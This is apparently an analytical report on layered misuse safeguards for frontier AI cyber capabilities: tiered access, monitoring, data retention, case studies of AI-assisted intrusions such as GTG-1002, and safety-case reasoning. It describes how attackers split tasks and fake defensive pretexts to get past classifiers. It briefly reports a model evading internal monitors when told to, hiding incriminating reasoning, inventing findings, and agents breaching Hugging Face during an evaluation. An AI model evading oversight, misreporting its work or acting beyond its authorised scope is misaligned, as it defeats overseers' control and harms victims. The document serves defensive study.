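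A developer could respond by keeping the list short, but that would exclude nearly all defenders. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners filled their 25 places in Specialized Access, about 5,000 people would have the fewest restrictions. That is less than 0.1% of the 5.5 million people in ISC2's count of the security workforce, which leaves out most developers who repair flaws. OpenAI has gone further towards a long list, with thousands of security professionals in Daybreak, so it should expect leaks to be routine.

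Tiers ease the dilemma because the most widely shared access is the least useful to steal. In Anthropic's exercises, someone with a stolen Defense account would have completed 4 of 50 attacks, compared with 34 with a stolen Red Team account. A company can therefore tolerate many leaks of Defense accounts. The lower tier may be enough for the volunteer who needs to check whether a reported flaw is real.

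The dilemma remains for exploit development and penetration testing, because small security firms need the same capabilities that criminals want. If a developer approved thousands of these firms, access would routinely leak, but approving only the best-known firms would leave the smaller clients of the others with weaker tests. A developer that approves thousands has to assume that malicious users already have some of the accounts, and the damage they do depends on how soon it detects them.

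## Monitoring use and responding to abuse

Developers detect malicious users by monitoring use. Unlike a classifier that judges one request or conversation, monitoring can connect evidence from different sessions and accounts, but often only after the user has received an answer.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

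Some jailbreak attempts also become obvious only when prompts are viewed together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each variation separately may miss the one that succeeds, but hundreds of nearly identical prompts from one account are easy to spot.

### From a stored conversation to a closed account

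The developer first has to keep a record of how its models are used. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days when other companies' software uses its models. The logs can contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier results.

Automated systems then search the records for signs of abuse, such as a series of requests that adds up to an attack, or a customer's account that suddenly behaves as if somebody else were using it. A match produces a flag, which is only a reason to look more closely, and usually a person then has to read some of the conversations. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations in the business data it keeps under its newest retention rules, for example after an automated flag. It logs every access, and the reviewers cannot alter the log.

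If the abuse looks real, the developer can restrict or close the account. OpenAI bases this decision on legal requirements, the severity of the abuse and whether the user has done it before. Timing is difficult because closing one account too early warns the attacker, who may abandon other accounts before investigators find them, but waiting lets the attacks continue.

The developer may be the only outsider who knows an attack has happened, so it also has to warn the victims, who can then change their passwords and search their networks. It can alert the authorities, who have powers that a company lacks. It can also use the case to fix its other safeguards, for instance by training its classifiers on the requests they missed.

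### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known example of the whole process is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

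The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tested whether a stolen password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. They relied mostly on standard open-source tools that penetration testers also use, so their software didn't identify them as attackers either.

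Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, the model spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People also chose the targets and decided which data to take, so the estimate measures Claude's share of the labor, not control over the operation. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, much faster than a person could type.

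Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The investigation took ten days, but Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first attack, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the group worked undetected. The group had enough time to break into several organizations and steal data. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams for continued spying, and closing a Claude account does not cut off that access.

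It is hard to say how much harm the bans prevented. Most of the roughly 30 targets had no confirmed intrusion, but their own defenses or Claude's mistakes may have protected them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack such as internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Security companies usually include these in their reports so that other organizations can check their own networks, and outsiders can also use them to test the reports' claims. Anthropic published no evidence for attributing the attack to China and didn't explain how it had calculated the 80% to 90% figure. It also had a commercial interest in the report, which presents Claude as a powerful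 tool and urges security teams to adopt AI for defense.

The criticism is fair, but it applies most to the attribution and the percentage, which rest on Anthropic's word. The finding that matters most for safeguards is that Anthropic's own model helped spies break into organizations because each small task looked harmless. The company had less reason to invent this embarrassing finding, which also fits the known limits of classifiers that judge one conversation at a time.

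### Cases from 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check than the 2025 report because it names malware and includes indicators of compromise. Some of it also matches other companies' findings. For example, it describes a suspected Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July.

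GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognize its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it. This makes warnings to victims less useful, because a published fingerprint of a malicious file no longer matches once the attacker changes the file.

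Another case, GTG-10007, shows how closely an attacker's work can resemble legitimate research. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search the software of network devices for flaws and test exploits on copies in their own lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month. A security researcher might do all of this for an honest purpose, but the same team also targeted about 50 organizations and took students' personal data from an education company. An investigator would have had little reason to suspect a crime without connecting the lab work to these intrusions. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not take back the exploits the team had already developed.

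Anthropic describes these selected cases as the most notable it has found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of these accounts had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

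A count of banned accounts can't show how well monitoring works, because it leaves out attackers who weren't caught. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models has the same limitation. These models' stricter safeguards may well have kept attackers away or made the models useless to them, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

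### Why most flags are wrong

Attackers are so rare among a model's users that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 10 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These invented numbers favor the detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious accounts | 9.9 | 0.1 |
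| 999,990 legitimate accounts | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

The share of flags that are correct is then

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Catching every attacker would barely change this, because only 10 of about 1,010 flags would be correct. The developer would have to reduce the false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate account in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

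If the developer banned every flagged account automatically, it would shut out about 1,000 innocent customers to stop 10 attackers. Human review avoids this, but at two hours per flag, 1,010 flags would take one person about a year. If the developer repeated the search every month, it would need around a dozen full-time reviewers, and a complicated case like GTG-1002 takes far longer than two hours. A developer with too few reviewers has to either raise the threshold for flags and miss more attackers, or let flags wait while the attacks continue.

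Legitimate security work makes the problem worse because it causes most of the false alarms. Normally, a developer can separate chance errors from real abuse by waiting to see whether an account triggers the detector again. This doesn't work for a penetration tester, whose legitimate work will keep triggering the detector for the same reason it did the first time.

Reviewers could also once treat a technically advanced attack as a sign of a government or a well-funded group. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is responsible, because individuals can run complex operations with AI. In its cases, a lone activist, separate criminal groups and a state espionage operator all sustained campaigns against several victims.

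Knowing who the users are can help reviewers considerably. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 false alarms come from security professionals who have verified their identity and described their work. If their activity matches the description, reviewers can leave those 800 flags until last. That leaves 200 false alarms and 10 correct flags to review first, so nearly 5% of those flags are correct instead of 1%, and there are only about a fifth as many to read.

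Whether an account's work matches its stated purpose matters more than whether its user has been verified. For example, OpenAI lets vetted defenders do more malware analysis and vulnerability testing, but its safeguards still block credential theft and the exploitation of other people's systems. A penetration tester normally works on a few clients' systems under contract. An account that attacks dozens of unrelated companies and government agencies, as GTG-1002 did, deserves attention even if it belongs to a real security firm.

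Developers shouldn't simply exempt verified users from monitoring, because attackers can steal their accounts or build a respectable record. One extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. He had apparently earned these payments, which made him look like an honest researcher.

### Speed and stolen accounts

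Attackers who use AI can finish before anyone reviews the first flag. In the September report, Anthropic describes a case in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Monitoring could still have protected the next victim, but it could hardly have saved this one unless an automated system had intervened almost immediately, which would have meant accepting many false alarms.

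The same criminals also stole an API key for an AI model from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key gives an attacker free use of the model and makes the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. If a software company's key normally produces thousands of programming requests a day, an intruder's requests are easy to overlook among them.

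Fraudulent resellers use stolen keys to sell cheap access to AI models, and they switch to another key when one stops working. A ban therefore barely disrupts the reseller's customers, while the developer has to tell the key's owner and start looking for the abusers again. Resale may also combine several criminals' requests under one account or spread one criminal's requests across many.

Attackers can also divide their work among AI companies. A group known as GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys, including keys for several providers' models. With these, an attacker could look for a flaw with one company's model and write the exploit with another's, so each company would have only part of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on GTG-1002 that it could see only what happened on Claude. Sharing information about attackers between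 companies helps, but usually only after one company has noticed something.

Cloud platforms and other intermediaries create a similar gap. When a business uses a model through a cloud provider or another company's product built on it, the developer may know the intermediary but not the person who typed the request. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI might restrict its more permissive models in such cases because it has less direct knowledge of the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. The same applied to customers whose data OpenAI does not keep.

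### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer has no records to search for patterns later.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ended this option for both models and for future models of similar ability. It required all traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic then deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company promised not to train models on the data or use it for any purpose other than safety.

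The rule changed nothing for people with ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. A criminal who opened such an account was therefore subject to monitoring before June. The new rule extended monitoring to businesses with special agreements, most of which presumably do not intend to attack anyone. The more likely danger is that an intruder or a dishonest employee will use a business's account, and Anthropic says stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

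Thirty days is also a compromise. It would cover most of the activity on the key that criminals used for three weeks. But a spy who prepared in January for a break-in in March could still escape notice, because Anthropic would have deleted the January conversations unless they had been flagged.

Customers had practical reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts before another company can store its data. Strict rules also govern who may read some information, such as privileged legal documents and reports on drug safety, so a bank or law firm may not be allowed to let Anthropic's reviewers see a flagged conversation. Stored conversations can also be a security risk. If a bank asks a model to review its code, for example, the log may list flaws that the bank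 hasn't yet repaired.

Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies in regulated industries could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the data retention requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

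About three weeks later, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer. The customer's staff investigate the flags, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

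The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed this temporary exception in late November. For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up the cross-request monitoring it called essential in August. It still runs real-time classifiers on their traffic and can withdraw the exception if it finds misuse. The customers are known businesses, which lowers the risk, but a thief who steals one of their keys is now more likely to go unnoticed.

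Once the new system is running, it should work well against such thieves, because the customer is also a victim and has good reason to act on a flag. It is less suited to abuse by the customer itself. In a large bank, the security team that receives the flag can investigate an employee in another department, but in a five-person firm, the flag may go to the very person who is misusing the system.

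### OpenAI's limits on zero retention

OpenAI wanted to keep offering zero data retention, but it too concluded that checking each interaction separately was no longer enough. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which uses automated checks to look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in encrypted storage to which only the customer has the keys. If the system finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

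OpenAI can therefore act on an alert without waiting for the customer, but must do so without reading the conversation. An alert labeled "exploit development, high severity" could result from the work of either a penetration tester or a thief. The customer can choose to share more information to clear up a misunderstanding. But an honest customer, such as a law firm, might have to refuse because the material is confidential, and a dishonest one could give the same reason for refusing or share only the harmless parts.

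OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. Its developer documentation describes two ways it can do this. In the first, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. In the second, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. These exceptions make data protection less predictable for customers, who had told OpenAI they needed predictability. OpenAI promises to notify affected customers in writing beforehand, which is fair to businesses that have done nothing wrong but also gives malicious customers time to switch providers before the logging begins.

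## What combining the safeguards gains, and what it costs

Removing knowledge, blocking requests, vetting users and monitoring accounts all let some attackers through. How much combining these safeguards helps depends on whether they fail on different occasions, which OpenAI assumed without saying so in December 2025. Nuclear engineers have made the same assumption about their safeguards for decades, and the Fukushima accident showed that it can be dangerously wrong.

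### From reactors to Swiss cheese

In nuclear safety, defense in depth means providing several levels of protection, so that if something fails at one level, other levels correct or compensate for it before it causes harm. These failures can be in equipment, behavior or organization, according to the foreword to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). Reactor designers had long used the idea when the agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, first described five levels in 1988, according to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017). The agency published the group's full report, INSAG-10, in 1996. The first level prevents most faults through careful design and operation. The other four detect the faults that still occur, control accidents, limit the damage if the reactor core melts, and protect people outside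 the plant.

The best-known image of layered protection is the Swiss cheese model of accidents by the British psychologist James Reason. Each layer is a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes open briefly because somebody makes a mistake. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as a poor design or a cut in the maintenance budget, which can go unnoticed for years and weaken several layers at once.

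In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems held up remarkably well under conditions far worse than they were designed for. However, the plant relied on a rule that a safety system must still work if any one component fails, and the tsunami disabled many components together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once.

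Common-cause failures are rare, so little can be learned about them from a single plant's records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to pool the data internationally. The equivalent for AI would be a shared record of bypasses that lists every layer each bypass got past.

Unlike a tsunami, an attacker looks for gaps that line up across the layers of defence. Nuclear plants also face this problem when they guard against theft and sabotage. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that a plant's physical barriers are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and somebody still has to respond. Similarly, a classifier that blocks an attacker's first hundred attempts achieves little if nobody closes the account before the attacker makes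 a thousand more.

### What shared failures do to the numbers

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the probability that a request gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three. Then 2% of harmful requests get through for the shared reason, and each safeguard misses another 8% separately:

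0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08^3 ≈ 0.0205

About 2% now get through, some twenty times as many as before. These numbers are invented, but they show that most of the risk comes from the shared failures, which let through 2%, while the separate ones let through only about 0.05%. A fourth safeguard with the same shared weakness would leave the total at 2%. If the developer instead reduced the shared part from a fifth of each safeguard's failures to a fiftieth, the total would fall to about 0.3%, even though each safeguard would still miss 10%.

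Overlap between safeguards makes each added layer less valuable, but the layers are still worth having. Three overlapping safeguards that together let through 2% of misuse attempts allow one-fifth as many as a single safeguard that lets through 10%.

The multiplication also assumes that an attacker has to beat all three safeguards at once. If each fails on one try in ten, an attacker who gets no feedback needs 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped a request, and can reuse what worked against the others, might need only about 30. Developers therefore have a reason to reveal little about why a request failed, but honest users need that information. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when it blocks a request.

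### How blocking, monitoring and vetting help one another

Safeguards can also do different jobs. Suppose each attempt by an attacker succeeds with probability s, gets the account banned with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing, so the attacker tries again. The probability of succeeding before a ban is then

P = s / (s + d)

With s = 0.001 and d = 0.01, this is 0.001 / 0.011, or about 9%. An attacker with ten accounts has a better chance that at least one of them will succeed:

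1 − (1 − 0.0909)^10 ≈ 0.61

Refusals and classifiers lower s, monitoring raises d, and vetting limits the number of accounts. The table shows what happens when the developer improves one or both probabilities. All the values are illustrative.

| | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.001, d = 0.01 | 9% | 61% |
| Blocking ten times better (s = 0.0001) | 1% | 9% |
| Monitoring ten times better (d = 0.1) | 1% | 9% |
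| Both ten times better | 0.1% | 1% |

Without monitoring, d is zero, so blocking only delays a persistent attacker, who eventually succeeds however small s is. Without blocking, the attacker probably succeeds on the first attempt, before any ban. Each safeguard therefore makes the other more useful. Vetting matters about as much in this example, since limiting an attacker to one account instead of ten reduces the risk from 61% to 9%.

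Shared weaknesses can undo the gain here too. If the same disguise gets an attacker's requests past both the classifier and the monitoring system, s rises and d falls. With s = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the chance of success on one account is 91% instead of 9%.

The model's most serious omission is that real attackers learn from their failures. It gives every attempt the same chance of success. Suppose an attacker learns enough from each banned account to double s on the next. With five accounts, the chance of success is 88%, compared with 38% without learning. The developer can also learn, by retraining its classifiers on the attempts it detects, so the outcome depends partly on who learns faster.

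The model also assumes immediate bans. In practice, a reviewer usually has to check a flag first, and because most flags are wrong, the developer can't raise d without banning many honest users. An attacker may also practice on another company's AI, where failed attempts won't get them banned by this developer. And the model gives every success equal weight, although one answer may be useless on its own while another is a working exploit.

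### GPT-6 Astra's set of safeguards

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a real product that uses such a combination. In the system card, OpenAI says it plans for three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It assesses the risk of an operation as a whole.

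For users without special access, the first safeguard is Astra's own refusal training, which stopped 91.5% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. OpenAI also restricts two kinds of dual-use work, automated vulnerability research at scale and the development of exploit chains. Its fast classifiers and slower reasoning model enforce these restrictions from outside Astra.

These two stages are not independent layers, because the reasoning model examines only what the fast classifiers pass to it. If, to use invented percentages again, the fast classifiers catch 95% of harmful conversations and the reasoning model recognizes 90% of those, the pair stops 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, which is less than either rate. OpenAI reduces this problem by using more than one fast classifier and passing on anything that any of them flags.

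Monitoring connects these checks to the user's account. When an account reaches a certain risk level, OpenAI may watch it more closely, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, restrict the strongest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. It can also switch the account to Astra's stricter refusal setting, and it gives the monitoring system more context for high-risk users. In the model above, suspicion lowers s and raises d for the same person, which makes further attempts less promising. But this works only if monitoring flags the account.

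Businesses that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each request showing which user made it. OpenAI can then act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole business.

Astra also has a misalignment monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning and its actions and can stop a task. It looks mainly for actions the user did not ask for, such as unauthorized changes to data, so it probably adds little protection when the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

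The number of effective layers also depends on the request. In OpenAI's tests, removing the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue raised its completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 5% to 90%, so the classifiers had accounted for nearly all the blocking. Removing them barely changed its completion of exploit chains and other advanced requests. An attacker who got past the classifiers would therefore have met a second barrier when asking for an exploit chain, but hardly any when asking for a proof of concept. Astra seems to follow the same pattern, completing hardly any proofs of concept under standard access but 92% under Blue.

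### Weaknesses the layers may share

For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers and from later monitoring to "decorrelate" them, or make their errors less alike. The argument for layers depends on this. The system card doesn't mention the same precaution for cybersecurity. OpenAI may well take it there too, but an outside reader can't assume so.

Safeguards that are trained separately can still fail for the same reason. One company writes the rules for refusals, classifiers and account reviews. If those rules wrongly treat a dangerous technique as harmless, each safeguard may work as intended and still let it through. A similar problem would arise if Anthropic put a technique in the wrong one of its four classes of cyber requests. The safeguards may also lack the same training examples, because a developer that has seen few attacks of a certain kind will have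 few examples of it for any layer.

The table applies this reasoning to four things an attacker might do.

| Attacker's approach | Refusals and classifiers | Vetting | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a permission that doesn't exist | Often fail, because the text looks the same | Establishes who the user is, but not who owns the target | May reveal attacks on many unrelated victims |
| Splits a task across conversations | Often fail, because each part looks harmless | Little effect | Can connect the parts |
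| Takes over a vetted account | Already relaxed for that account | Fails | May reveal a change in behavior |
| Uses a technique the developer's rules overlook | Likely to fail | Little effect | Likely to fail unless something else looks suspicious |

Refusals and classifiers share most of their weaknesses in this table because both judge the content of a conversation. Monitoring uses other evidence, so it sometimes catches misuse that they miss. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, each small task looked harmless, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. This supports the premise that safeguards can fail in different ways, though detection came too late for several victims.

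Trusted access weakens the combination in another way, by replacing one layer with another. If the vetting fails, as it reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, fewer barriers remain around the strongest available capabilities.

A decision about how to run a system can also remove several layers at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later tested the case and concluded that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident happened because those safeguards did not cover the environment where the agents ran, and adding another layer to the public product would not have helped.

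### A safety case for the whole system

A developer can write a safety case to decide whether a combination of safeguards is good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous skill from arguments that safeguards keep the skill under control. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so its safety case has to rely on safeguards.

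*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. The developer uses refusal training, identity checks, classifiers and account bans. It also pays people for reporting jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains its models on the known ones. It aims to show that the model adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm.

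Experts first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain useful answers to those requests. For each team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent trying to evade the safeguards.

Bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. The red team keeps its accounts, but the developer tells it when an account would have been banned and adds a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long another team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer can then combine the results into a single estimate of how much time the whole system adds to an attack.

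The next step converts this time into risk. For a given situation, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of serious attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer estimates R without the model and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

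Safeguards help by making attacks take longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and could use three a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who gives up after a month won't reach it.

The developer continues testing after release, because the larger group of users will find new jailbreaks. In an example simulation, Clymer and colleagues assume that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk then takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month still has time.

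That result applies much better to slow projects than to cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 who work for at least two weeks, and leave faster threats as an open problem. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and state-backed groups have far more money and skill than those novices. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in biology, where it worries less about a single bad answer because an attacker would probably need repeated help. In cybersecurity, a single working exploit may be enough for a break-in.

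Cybersecurity also has many routes to harm, so it is hard to choose representative requests to test. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing malicious tasks that are particularly easy or close to benign work. If attackers cannot get help even with those, they probably cannot get it with others. But developers deliberately allow much of the work near the boundary between benign and malicious.

The authors call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the final risk figure deserves little confidence. The approach is still useful because it requires a developer to write down its assumptions about bans, attackers and response times. Critics can then challenge a specific assumption instead of a general claim that the safeguards are strong.

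### What tests of whole systems have found

The UK AI Security Institute, which got past every system it tested, also found that protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to its research list. Well-defended systems can therefore share a weakness even when different companies build them.

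Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) likewise treats the early bypasses of Fable 5 as a failure of its restrictions. Anthropic considered the jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor and argued that its other defenses would limit the harm from serious ones. Neither position establishes how the whole system would perform, because a jailbreak shows that blocking failed on some requests, but not whether monitoring would have stopped the user before an attack succeeded.

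OpenAI's tests of Astra leave a similar gap. The company's internal searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and it added countermeasures. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or one chip running for about 23 years. Four private firms then looked for jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria and found none.

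The firms had more information than ordinary users, including feedback on decisions at different stages of the safeguards, which makes their failure to find a serious jailbreak more impressive. But their task was to get past refusals and classifiers, so the result is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would detect a stolen account or ban a patient attacker in time. The safeguards section of the system card also reports no test of Astra's misuse protections by the UK institute or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

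CAISI's favorable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own account. The company has promised designated government partners early access to future models and their safeguards so that officials can test both before release. Publishing the results would make this testing more valuable.

Even independent tests can mislead, because a monitor may do well against the attack strategies that testers selected and badly against one they left out. In November 2026, the UK institute published a case study of how the choice of strategies can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

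The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also favors layering safeguards because individual ones are unreliable. This expert judgment deserves weight, but a developer can learn how often its own safeguards fail together only by testing its own system.

### When more layers make things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can themselves cause accidents, because they add parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

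Most AI safeguards add little danger when they fail. A classifier that misses an attack, for example, usually leaves the victim no worse off than if there had been no classifier. But some safeguards can cause harm themselves. A monitor might pause an agent halfway through repairing a server, and a thief who gets hold of stored conversations might learn which flaws a bank hasn't fixed. Developers can limit these risks by testing interruptions and storing less data, but each additional layer creates more cases to test.

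Redundancy can also change how people behave. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that guards may pay less attention when they expect others to catch an intruder, and that organizations may take greater risks because they feel protected. Each additional guard could also turn out to be a thief. At an AI company, the classifier team might tolerate a weakness because it relies on monitoring, while the reviewers assume that the classifiers have stopped the worst requests.

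Testing each layer alone can counter this neglect. OpenAI does so when it measures Astra's refusals with the classifiers switched off. A company could also make one person responsible for the result of the whole system. Neither measure stops the company from using its improved safeguards to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using several would add no protection. The paper is mainly about the behavior of AI systems rather than misuse by people, so its findings don't measure the overlap between classifiers and account bans. But the method transfers well, and a developer could use it to choose the next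 safeguard by asking which existing failure it would cover.

Critics can also object that layered safeguards let companies justify releasing models they would otherwise keep private. Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public because it had put classifiers around the model, and OpenAI released Astra after deciding that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If the safeguards are weaker than the companies believe, the public may face more risk than if the companies had built no safeguards and kept the models private.

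The objection is serious, but it is an objection to overestimating the safeguards, not to layering them. Keeping a model private also denies defenders its help. The safety case partly answers the objection, because the developer has to set a limit on risk before release and restrict access if later evidence shows that the risk exceeds it. But the developer still chooses the limit and judges most of the evidence. OpenAI's full report on Astra's safeguards remains internal, partly because some details would help attackers. An independent institute could read such a report in confidence and publish its conclusion.

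### The friction adds up

Every safeguard that can stop a request also stops some honest users. If three safeguards each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop

1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 0.059

or 5.9%. If all three made the same mistakes, the total would stay at 2%. Independent errors therefore help against attackers but increase the burden on everyone else.

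Wrongful stops disrupt long tasks more than short ones. If each request has a 5.9% chance of a wrongful stop and the stops are independent, a coding agent that makes 20 requests has about a 70% chance of at least one interruption. In practice, interruptions will probably cluster among security workers, whose ordinary tasks tend to trigger several safeguards, so the average understates how often those users are interrupted.

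Some blocks are unnecessary. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after the model's launch and being moved to a weaker model. The question later received a normal answer. OpenAI also expected Astra to have more friction at launch than it intended in the long run.

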